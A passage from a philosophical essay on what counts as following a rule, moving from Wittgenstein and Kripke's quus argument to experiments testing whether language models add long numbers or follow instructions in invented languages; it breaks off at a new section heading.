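# Judging whether a system follows a rule: behaviour, inner states, correction and consequences as criteria

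## Acting in accord with a rule, following it, and what a criterion is

People follow rules when they add, spell, play chess or obey a road sign. They do what the rule requires, and they do it because of the rule. Philosophers of language and mind disagree about what justifies saying that a person, an animal or a machine is following a given rule when the only evidence so far is a run of correct results. Most of the modern discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

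Wittgenstein's best-known case is a pupil who has, by the usual standards, mastered the natural numbers (remark §185). His teacher trains him to respond to orders of the form "+n", so that at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil doesn't see the problem. He points to the series and replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since he got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". He compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

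It helps to write the two rules down as functions that give the next number after n:

f(n) = n + 2, for every n

g(n) = n + 2 for n below 1000; n + 4 from 1000 to just under 2000; n + 6 from 2000 to just under 3000; and so on

Below 1000 the two functions agree everywhere. All five hundred steps from 0 to 1000 are correct by f and equally correct by g, so no test within that stretch can tell a pupil who has learned f from one who has learned g. A longer test would catch this pupil, but not one whose rule changes at a million. Wittgenstein had already asked, in §145, how far a learner must continue a series before we may say that he has mastered it, and answered that nobody can state a limit. (Saul Kripke's sceptic, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out, later turned this gap into a doubt about whether there are any facts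 about meaning at all.)

### Accord and following

Up to 1000, then, everything the pupil wrote was in accord with "add 2". Behaviour accords with a rule when it is what the rule requires, whatever produced it. After 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the continuation 12, 14, 16 accords with "add 2" and 13, 19, 20 does not. We can tell this without knowing who wrote the numbers or why.

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that every action accords with infinitely many rules, because for any condition that holds at the time, there is a rule that requires the action under that condition. A driver who stops at a red light on a Tuesday accords with "stop at red lights" and also with "stop on Tuesdays". To follow a rule is to do what it requires because of the rule. The driver follows only the rule about lights, since the day of the week doesn't explain the stop.

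Someone can also make mistakes while following a rule. A person who forgets to carry a 1 is still adding, whereas the pupil's 1004 looks more like a correct step under a different rule than a mistake in "add 2". Wittgenstein warns in §143 that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one, so telling these cases apart takes judgement.

The difficult words are "because of", which Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, explains in terms of a speaker's reasons. He imagines a parrot, or a machine, that correctly produces the sounds "2, 4, 6, 8" and so on past 1000. It has no sense that 1002 is right and 1004 would be wrong, it is not trying to follow anything, and it has no idea that there are rules. A person who writes 1002 has a reason, which is that the rule requires it. If asked why the rule requires that, he soon runs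 out of reasons, but he still had the first one. Child adds that a person can treat a rule as a rule without being able to state it. A chess player may be unable to recite the rules and yet follow them, provided she can judge that a bishop may not move like that.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, whom Child is answering, doubt that anyone can draw this distinction for the use of language. They argue that any attempt either relies on claims that Wittgenstein rejected, counts every regularity as rule-following, or assumes the distinction without explaining it. Child more or less accepts the last description. He holds that no one can say what following a rule is without using the notion of a rule, and he sees nothing wrong with that. This is a fair reply about the concept, but it helps little with hard cases. Child's parrot and machine lack understanding because he describes them that way. They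 show that a system can act in accord with a rule without following it, but imagined examples can't show which actual machines do this.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains "because of" differently. It argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule takes place within a practice where other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On this account, the machine lacks a place in that practice, whereas Child looked for what was missing in the machine's own reasons. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes software agents that develop their own signalling system while training on a shared task. According to the paper, whether these agents follow a rule or merely accord with it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and the structural facts are the same either way.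 Even if so, some commitments can be better supported by argument than others.

Experiments can test part of this distinction. In the tests behind *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) wrote stories under several conditions. Some prompts only exposed the model to rare bigrams, pairs of units that seldom occur side by side. Others described the same bigrams as building blocks of the words of a new language and told the model to write a story of about 20 sentences in it. If strange output came only from exposure to strange material, both kinds of prompt should have had the same effect. Their effects differed in the raw output of four of the five models. For the fifth, a Llama model, the researchers could not reliably tell the instructed stories from those that followed exposure alone. Exposure alone also had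 a detectable effect on every model, so the instruction did not appear to be the only influence on any of them. For most of these models, at least, the instruction makes a difference of its own, which rules out one kind of coincidence but does not settle Child's question of whether the model had a reason.

### "The rule by which he proceeds"

To say that a person is following a rule is to assume that there is a particular rule he is following. In §82 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what he means by "the rule by which he proceeds" and offers three possible answers: the hypothesis that satisfactorily describes the person's observed use of words, the rule the person looks up when he uses signs, or the rule he gives when asked what his rule is.

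These usually agree, so nobody needs to choose between them, but they can differ. Suppose a cashier's till receipts fit the hypothesis that she rounds every price to the nearest five cents. The rule on the chart taped to her till, which she glances at each time, is to round down, and when a customer asks, she says she always rounds up. Each of the three has some claim to be the rule by which she proceeds, and Wittgenstein does not rank them. Even the chart does not determine the rule by itself, because she could read it in more than one way. In §86 he imagines a workman who uses a table of signs and pictures, and points out that one could read the table straight across or follow some other scheme of arrows.

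Wittgenstein then considers a case in which none of these answers is available, building on an example from §79. A speaker uses a personal name, "N", and when asked whom he means, he describes a man he saw in certain places, who looked a certain way and went by that name. When one item in the description turns out to be false, the speaker does not conclude that there was no N. He drops the item and keeps using the name. So the definition he gave was not quite the rule he was using, since he was prepared to withdraw and alter it. Observation does not reveal a clear rule either, and he consults no table. Wittgenstein remarks that the speaker does not know the rule himself, and asks what meaning the phrase "the rule by which he proceeds" is supposed to have left.

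The natural reading is that it has none left in this case. The next remark, §83, is aimed at the tempting thought that there must still be a rule somewhere behind the use, the table and the answer. People in a field amuse themselves with a ball. They start various games, leave many unfinished, throw the ball about aimlessly and chase one another with it. An onlooker says that they have been playing one ball game the whole time and following definite rules at every throw. As in Yamada's point about accord, he could no doubt write down rules that every throw satisfied, given enough ingenuity, but it would not follow that anyone was playing by them.

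### The apparatus and what it does

Something in the person may produce the use we observe. Many people first think of the pupil's understanding as a state inside him that produces the right or wrong numbers. Wittgenstein considers this view in §146 and replies that the application is still a criterion of understanding. A criterion is, roughly, a ground for applying a word, where that ground is part of the word's meaning. Wittgenstein then asks whether a person who knows how to apply a rule knows it all the time, day and night, or only while thinking of it.

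Wittgenstein discusses the inner state itself in §149, using knowledge of the alphabet as his example. He writes that anyone who calls this knowledge a state of the mind is thinking of a state of a mental apparatus, perhaps of the brain, by which we explain how the knowledge shows itself. He calls such a state a disposition. He then objects that there ought to be two different criteria for such a state, one being "a knowledge of the construction of the apparatus, quite apart from what it does", and the other being what the apparatus does. *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities* (Morelli, 2018) quotes the newer translation, which contrasts finding out the structure of the apparatus with its effects.

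Wittgenstein is stating what a person who talks of an inner apparatus must provide, not proposing his own theory that knowledge has two criteria. Suppose a teacher explains that a child can recite the alphabet because her brain is in the alphabet state, but the only way to find out whether a brain is in that state is to have the child recite. The explanation then adds nothing to the fact that she can recite it. To add something, the teacher would need a way to identify the state independently of its effects. People who say that a child knows the alphabet have hardly ever looked for such a way, and they use the word "knows" perfectly well without it.

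In §149, "disposition" means a state of an apparatus. Elsewhere in the literature, and from here on, it means what a person or thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Morelli argues that Wittgenstein objected only to the first use. In later notes on psychology, Wittgenstein calls knowing and understanding dispositions to distinguish them from states of consciousness such as pain. He observes that a lapse of attention does not interrupt them and that it may take a test to show they are still present. Someone who has understood a word since yesterday has not been understanding it continuously in the way that a tooth can ache all day.

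Whether a reader's internal construction matters seems to depend on the case. In §157 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines people who are trained to read aloud as if they were reading machines. A beginner produces a few correct sounds by accident, and later the teacher announces that he can read. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because what changed was his behaviour. But with a mechanical reader like a pianola, a piano that plays from a punched roll, he thinks one could sensibly say that the machine began to read when certain parts had been connected by wires. So he allows construction to determine when a machine began to read, but not when a trained human did. A neural network fits neither case comfortably, since it is a machine that acquired its abilities by training.

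### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein explained the word "criterion" by contrasting it with "symptom" in the Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s. His example is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says "this man has angina, because I found the bacillus in his blood" has given the criterion. One who says "because his throat is inflamed" has given a symptom, something that experience has shown to go with the disease. Saying that a man with the bacillus has angina is a loose way of restating the definition, while saying that everyone with an inflamed throat has it is a hypothesis, which might be false.

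Hertzberg (2022), in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, uses football to illustrate the difference between a criterion and evidence. The criterion of a goal is that the ball passes the goal line while in play. A person outside the stadium can tell from a sudden roar that the home team has scored, but a roar is not what anyone means by a goal. Hertzberg also gives a rough way to tell the two apart. We ask for criteria with "When do we say that...?" or "What do you mean by calling it...?", and normally for evidence with "What makes you think so?" If we ask the pupil's teacher when we say that someone has mastered "+2", she will answer that we say so when he goes on 1002, 1004, 1006. If we ask what makes her think that this boy has mastered it, she may mention that his sister coached him.

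What counts as a criterion can change. Doctors once took a stopped heart as the criterion of death, and the law in some countries now uses loss of brain function. Wittgenstein notes in §79 that something observed to accompany a phenomenon today may be used to define it tomorrow, and in the Blue Book he admits that for most words we could say which ground is the criterion only by deciding arbitrarily on the spot. If neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that went with correct addition in everyone they tested, the pattern would be a symptom of knowing how to add, and it could become a criterion only if people began to use the word "add" differently.

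Hertzberg argues that the angina passage, though clear and easy to quote, misled the later debate. From the 1950s to the 1970s, many commentators took "criterion" to be a key to Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and they based their understanding of the word largely on this passage. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he mostly uses it without explanation, to draw attention to how people use some other word. The medical example could mislead because it has one defining test, settled by a science, that decides every case, whereas in §164 Wittgenstein writes that we use the word "read" for a family of cases and apply different criteria in different circumstances. Commentators also disputed whether a criterion can be met while the judgement is false.

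### What it means for criteria to be independent

If there are several criteria for following a rule, we want to know whether they are independent of one another. "Independent" can mean three things here.

"He is in the brain state that produces correct sums" and "he produces correct sums" differ in meaning. But if nobody can identify the state except by the sums, checking one claim also checks the other. Wittgenstein makes this objection in §149 of the *Philosophical Investigations*.

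They may also be open to separate checks. A ruler shows whether a triangle's sides are equal, and a protractor shows whether its angles are. In a flat plane, a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, so if the results conflict, at least one measurement is wrong.

Finally, two criteria may be able to disagree, so that both checks are done properly and still give different verdicts on one case. Wittgenstein describes something like this in §141, where he asks when we should say that a particular way of applying a picture has come before someone's mind. He finds that we accept two kinds of criteria, the picture the person has, in his imagination or on paper, and the use he makes of it over time. These conflict when, for example, someone has a drawing of a cube before him and applies it to a triangular prism. Wittgenstein explains that they can conflict because people in general apply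 this picture in a certain way, which leads us to expect a different use. Some method of projection would make the drawing fit the prism, so the picture and the use conflict only against the background of what people normally do. To that extent, even criteria that disagree may both depend on normal practice. Here "independent" will mean that criteria can be checked separately and can disagree, because a mere difference in meaning is too weak to be useful.

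The list of behaviour, inner state and practical consequences as the criteria of following a rule is a reconstruction; Wittgenstein gives no such list himself. Its parts come from remarks on different subjects: the three answers in §82, the apparatus in §149, the picture and its use in §141, the signs by which an onlooker recognises a corrected mistake in §54, and remarks such as §142, where weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason. Hertzberg counts 41 remarks in the book that contain the word "criterion", and in 21 of them it occurs in a question, often one that Wittgenstein leaves to the reader. Hertzberg classifies only two of the 41 as concerning how someone means a rule. In one of these, §190, Wittgenstein does answer that the criterion for how we mean a formula is, "for example", the way we always use it and the way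 we were taught to use it. The words "for example" are a reason not to read even this as a complete account. The list therefore has to be justified by how well it sorts cases, and not by Wittgenstein's authority.

### Learned systems

Neural networks are useful test cases because they learn from examples, without a programmer writing down the rule they are to apply. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) recounts that early artificial intelligence relied on explicit rules, which many researchers came to find too brittle outside small artificial domains. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed simple function to the total and passes the outcome on. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and changes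 all the weights slightly to shrink the error, repeating this many times. For addition, the examples might be sums of numbers below 1000, which is then the network's training range. Testing whether it adds correctly beyond 1000 repeats the test that Wittgenstein's teacher gave the pupil. Researchers can study the network's behaviour by giving it many more sums than a pupil would do. They can also study its insides without relying on its answers, since they can read every weight and every intermediate number. In an intervention, they change one of those numbers and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If the network is a language model, they can also ask it what rule it used. Its reply is another output of the same weights, so it does not directly show how the network works, but researchers can compare it with the network's sums and with what they find inside it.

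## Regular behaviour as a criterion

The simplest way to judge whether a child, a calculator or a neural network follows the rule for addition is to set some sums and mark the answers. On this view, a system follows a rule if it does, or would do, what the rule requires. Cases that have not come up must count because a system can act in accord with a rule without following it. A driver who stops at a red light on a Tuesday acts in accord with a rule to stop on Tuesdays. But he would also stop at a red light on a Wednesday and drive through a green one on a Tuesday, so he is following the rule about lights. This criterion applies to people and machines alike, and nobody has to look inside them.

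### Kripke's sceptic

The best-known argument against this view comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The figure is arbitrary. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for each person there is some size that she has never reached. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks why she is so sure. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always used "plus" and "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

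x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done has the same answer under both functions. If she meant quus all along, and wants to keep using the word as before, she should now answer 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild. But it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. Her past answers can't do this, because they fit both functions. She may reply that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of answers: count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". She has only counted small heaps, so perhaps she meant an operation that matches counting for those and gives 5 for anything bigger. He can also reinterpret the words of any instruction she adds to explain "count". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of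 Philosophy, Kripke also considers mental images, a special feeling of meaning plus, the greater simplicity of addition and the workings of an adding machine, among other candidates, and argues that none of them excludes quus. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her made it true that she meant plus. If there was no such fact in the past, there is none now either. Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions, not just arithmetical ones.

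Kripke's sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full access to everything in her mind and behaviour that might bear on the question. If she still can't point to a fact that made it addition, he concludes that there was none. By contrast, when people can't recall whether they locked the front door, there is a fact that they have forgotten. Most readers therefore take the argument to be about what the facts are and not about how anyone knows them, although the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg, for one, disagrees.

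A teacher marking an exam has the ordinary doubt. She assumes there is a fact about what the child has learned, and each new sum helps her find it, since an answer of 125 to 68 + 57 rules out this particular quus. Kripke's question, whether there is any such fact, remains after she has finished marking. He called the sceptic's conclusion intolerable and looked to the practices of a community for a way to live with the argument.

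### What she would have answered

The obvious reply is that the sceptic has looked only at what she did. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) remarks that an object seems able to have a disposition whatever its actual behaviour has been. The reply, known as dispositionalism, goes like this:

1. She has dispositions to answer sums that nobody has set her yet.
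2. For any two numbers, she is disposed to answer with their sum.
3. The function she means by "+" is the one whose values she is disposed to give.

So she means addition. Kripke doesn't deny that people have such dispositions, and they are enough to answer his original example. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have said 125, so she was not disposed to give the values of the quus function in that example. He objects to the other two steps. Against the claim that she is disposed to give every sum, he argues that her dispositions cover only finitely many sums and include dispositions to make mistakes. Against the claim that her dispositions fix what she means, he argues that what she would say is different from what she ought to say.

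### Numbers too large to add

Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Her dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did.

Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions cover as many cases as a rule does. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a person who can add would give the right sum for any numbers if her limits did not get in the way. Kripke thought that nobody could say what she would do with a vastly enlarged brain. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, discussed Jerry Fodor's reply that physicists accept that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even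 though nobody knows everything that would be true if gases were ideal. But Boghossian saw that some idealisations don't show what a thing is able to do. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that does not mean that tortoises can overtake hares. Since nobody had a general account of which idealisations are allowed, Boghossian left it to Kripke to show that the one about addition was not.

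He later took the opposite view. In a 2015 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the glass can stay exactly as it is on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need a brain perhaps the size of the universe to add inaccessible numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody would say she has that potential now. His argument seems right about a single disposition to answer any sum.

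The objection that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums may be less damaging if the dispositions are simpler. In column addition, each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and most adults can manage all of them. Every sum, however long, consists of these steps repeated, so the person's ability seems to cover everything except the repetition. The sceptic can still suggest that she means to repeat the step up to the trillionth column and write 5 after that. Blackburn's critics also object that saying she *uses* a procedure already assumes that she follows a rule.

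David Lewis defended the naive answer that someone doing addition intends to go on in the same way, because nothing in her amounts to an intention to do something different at the trillionth column. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that, other things being equal, people mean the most natural candidate that fits their use. Quaddition is less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra "or". Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis is simplest. This matters for an account of how speakers know their own meaning, but much less for an engineer, who judges a network from outside and has to infer its rule anyway.

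### Mistakes

Suppose that Smith answers 28 whenever she is asked for 19 + 19, because she never carries the 1. On the simple theory that people's dispositions to use a symbol determine what they mean by it, she means by "+" a function like addition but without carrying, and 28 is correct. The same reasoning would make every regular mistake correct. In Boghossian's example, a person calls certain cows "horse" on dark nights. On the simple theory, his word "horse" means "horse or cow".

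Dispositionalists reply that only some dispositions count. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* describes Jared Warren's 2020 version, which counts the answer a person would stably give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or fumes interferes with her thinking. This version handles slips well, but it helps less with Smith, who forgets to carry even when she is sober and rested.

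Lane describes the general difficulty as a choice between two dangers. If the theory lets in too many dispositions, it has to count the person who sneezes whenever she hears "57". If it excludes all dispositions except those to give the correct sum, it uses the idea of a correct answer to explain what makes an answer correct. Boghossian gives a reason to think that no list of conditions will avoid both dangers. What someone judges depends on what else he believes. A man may call a currawong a magpie because he thinks magpies are the only birds in the area, and indefinitely many other beliefs could mislead him. A list of conditions that ruled them all out would have to mention beliefs and what they are about, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

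This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain what meaning is without mentioning meaning, but not for a teacher who already has the concept of addition and wants to know whether a child has mastered it. She can ask whether he gives the sum when he is rested and paying attention, and treat the odd wrong answer as a slip. Regular behaviour is then a defeasible criterion, meaning that it is sufficient in normal circumstances but further facts could overturn the judgement. The circularity doesn't undermine this use, but it does mean that the criterion can't be used to answer the sceptic.

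### Would and ought

Kripke also objects that dispositionalism misdescribes the relation between what a speaker means and how she answers. A disposition is only a fact about what she would answer. If she means addition by "plus", she should answer 125 to "68 + 57" to keep to what she meant, but it doesn't follow that she will, since she may be tired or careless.

Many philosophers, including Glüer, Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, reply that meaning doesn't prescribe anything. If "+" means plus, then 125 is the correct answer and 5 is incorrect, but whether anyone ought to give the correct answer depends on what they are trying to do. Someone who wants to mislead a thief about the code to a safe has a good reason to give the wrong one. Lane makes a similar reply in a footnote, saying that people who want to communicate need to be consistent, and that this practical need seems enough to bridge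 the gap between how they are disposed to use words and how they ought to use them.

This counts strongly against the idea that meaning is prescriptive. But both sides accept the distinction between correct and incorrect answers, and a dispositional theory still has to account for it. Boghossian understands the normativity of meaning in this modest sense, that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. On his reading, a dispositional theory could in principle explain those conditions, perhaps by appealing to the proper functioning of a person's cognitive mechanisms, if it could pick out the right dispositions without circularity. The objection about "ought" then becomes mostly the objection about mistakes, which is no easier to answer.

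### Sums longer than any in training

Researchers can investigate what a trained network would do far more thoroughly than what a person would do. They can fix its weights, have it always give its highest-scoring output, and test it on thousands of sums without fatigue or further learning affecting its answers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that even this testing can't show that the network has acquired a rule. The training examples correspond to the sums that Kripke's adder did in the past. Success on new examples, even ones outside the training range, only makes this finite list longer.

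The argument is sound, but it applies equally to school exams. Barman and colleagues see one difference in that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed set of judgements about fixed cases. They also conclude that Kripke's argument gives us a reason to expect networks to fail beyond their training range, but it doesn't seem to. Quus fits the past sums of a person who will get every future sum right, so the argument can't be used to predict who will get them wrong.

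Finite examples can even settle all the remaining cases, provided that one may assume something about the form of the function. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, show this for operations on lists. Suppose that an unknown operation turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. Assume that replacing items gives the same result whether one does it before or after the operation, and that the same goes for deleting every item of a chosen value. Then the result for [2, 4, 3] follows:

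- Deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 comes before 2.
- Deleting the 3 leaves [2, 4], which must become [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2.
- Deleting the 2 leaves [4, 3], which must become [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4.

Only [3, 4, 2] fits, so the operation reverses the list. The same single example also determines the result for lists of every length. Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could then ask what justifies the assumptions.

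Experiments can test whether a particular network goes on correctly. For their addition tests, Barman and colleagues further trained six existing language models, most of them small, on 50,000 sums each. The longest numbers in training had between 6 and 30 digits, depending on the model. They then tested each model on numbers within its training range, on numbers one or two digits longer, and on numbers three or four digits longer. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

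They also trained versions with extra help. One kind had a separate number system that took in each number by its digit columns and produced the answer digit by digit. Another added information about each number's value to the ordinary text. A third, which they tried on one model, labelled the digits to show which ones belonged in the same column. The table gives the percentage of sums correct for four of the six models.

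| Model | Longest training numbers | Version | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | plain text | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | separate number system | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | plain text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | added number values | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
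| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | added number values | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | added number values | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The other two models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30 and 36 per cent right within their range in the plain version, so their results on the longer sums show little. The rest, like Wittgenstein's pupil, went wrong soon after the point where their examples stopped, but they don't seem to have switched to another recognisable rule as he did.

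The column labels are the most instructive of the aids because they contain no information about how to add or carry, yet with them Qwen3-0.6B went from 0 to 34 per cent on the longest sums. What the network learned from its examples evidently depended in part on how easily it could line up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numerals and whether it can add them, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

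### Forming a rule, applying it and repeating it

Because a single score mixes several abilities, Barman and colleagues tested some of them separately. They used ten models with between 135 million and 70 billion weights, each as its developers had released it.

The test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply it to a second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest at $17 each. When asked for the answers directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 90.2. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. So two models with nearly the same score on ordinary problems differed considerably in how well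 they could form a rule and apply it to a new problem.

Larger numbers lowered the scores much further. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B to 2.3 per cent, although Llama still wrote the correct formula for more than 85 per cent of the original problems. Qwen3-32B scored 45.3 per cent in a control with the same labelled quantities but no formula, so having to use a formula made little difference. Its difficulty was apparently with calculating on long numbers.

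To test application alone, the researchers stated the rule in each of 500 geometry problems, for example that a point lies on the unit sphere if x² + y² + z² = 1, and asked for a calculation followed by yes or no. They then checked the working behind every correct answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80 per cent correctly and had sound working for 69 per cent. For OLMo-2-32B the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the problems, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. OLMo's correct answers accord with the rule, but for most of them the working gives no reason to think that the model applied it. For the two larger Qwen3 models, almost every correct answer came with sound working.

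The researchers report results of the repetition test for five of the models. They supplied a procedure for column addition: add the last digits and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, drop the last digits and repeat. The model had to write down the state of the calculation at each step. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 per cent of five-digit problems and 39 per cent of 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 0.

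Qwen3-32B got 90 of the five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the right answer, 96,460. Over sums of all lengths, it dropped the used digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but its carry was right in only 49.4 per cent of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. It must have reached most of its correct answers by some method other than the procedure it wrote out.

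Barman and colleagues tested none of the most capable systems of 2026, and they switched off the option that lets the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning at length before answering. They note that tools or training on intermediate steps may extend the range further. The results show that a system can give correct answers without executing the rule correctly, but they don't show how today's strongest systems do arithmetic.

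### Instructions in an invented language

In the addition tests, the networks had to learn the rule from examples. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead described invented languages in ordinary English, with no sample of correct output, and had each model produce 50 responses to each task. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, both with and without written reasoning. They also searched eight large collections of training text for representative strings from the prompts and answers, and found nothing that looked like the tasks.

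In the story tasks, the models used rare letter pairs more when instructed to write in a language built from them than after exposure alone. In GPT-4o's typical story, these pairs rose from 0.2 to 56.6 per cent of all letter pairs. In OLMo's they rose from 3.0 to 32.8 per cent, and in Llama's only from 0 to 0.04 per cent. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the increases may not be due to the instruction alone, but repeating letters from the prompt can't account for gaps as large as GPT-4o's.

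In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version also required the extra verb to have nothing to do with the first. Words that occur together in English tend to be related in meaning, so a model that only continued familiar patterns should have kept choosing related verbs. In all five cases, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter instruction.

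The translation tasks were harder and had answer keys. One combined about 17 requirements, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. The median similarity to the key, where 1 is the highest score, was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes matched a key exactly.

These results are good evidence that what an instruction means can affect the output, as following a rule requires. They don't solve Kripke's problem, since a model's 50 stories also fit endless other readings of the same instruction. The low scores don't show that a model failed to take in the rule, because the researchers looked only at outputs and, as they say, can't distinguish a model that never represented the rule from one that had trouble producing the right form.

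### Absent or only hard to carry out

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. Similarly, a tired adult who gets a 50-digit sum wrong still knows how to add. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post of March 2025, points out that nobody asks nine-year-olds to multiply six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. The model o1-mini got 69.2 per cent of such products right in the results the post describes. A child who can multiply two four-digit numbers passes, though she might do worse than o1-mini on the longer products. It would be unfair to fail the model by a standard that no one applies to the child. The post also reports that GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached almost perfect accuracy on this kind of multiplication after special training, which is a reason not to treat failure as a fixed limit of small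 networks.

The way scores fall as sums get longer helps somewhat to distinguish the two explanations. If a system gets each column right with probability p, and its slips are independent, it gets a whole n-digit sum right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98, this gives 90 per cent at 5 digits and 49 per cent at 35. An adder who knows the rule but sometimes slips would therefore show a steady decline, because longer sums offer more chances to slip. The plain version of SmolLM-135M doesn't fit this pattern. It scored nearly 95 per cent on sums of up to six digits, and the same slip rate should have given about 90 per cent at seven or eight digits, but it scored 15.9 per cent. Its failure was tied to the edge of its training range, which counts against the explanation that it knew the rule and only made occasional slips.

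A gradual decline in accuracy is compatible with competence but doesn't prove it. Qwen3-32B's fall from 90 to 39 per cent is much closer to the curve for steady slips, and the scores alone could be those of a competent adder that makes occasional mistakes. But its carries were no better than a constant guess, so its answers did not come from a slightly unreliable execution of the procedure on the page.

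Another test is to remove the suspected obstacle. An adult who fails at a 50-digit sum in her head usually succeeds with pencil and paper. Barman and colleagues tried something similar with a simpler task, in which a small network had to determine at each point in a list whether all the numbers so far were positive. Training it to write down its answer so far after every number let it handle longer lists, but its accuracy still collapsed eventually. The network evidently failed partly because it had trouble carrying out the rule, but the experiment doesn't show what else limited it.

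Calling a wrong answer a slip also assumes that we know which rule the system was following, which is the same circularity the dispositionalist faced. We could describe SmolLM as an adder that fails beyond six digits, or as a perfect follower of a function that equals addition up to six digits and matches whatever the network outputs beyond that. With a tired person, we prefer the first kind of description partly because we have independent evidence of tiredness, which also affects her spelling and driving. To count a network's wrong answers as slips in the same way, we would need comparable evidence of what interfered, which the wrong answers alone can't provide.

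## Internal structure as a criterion

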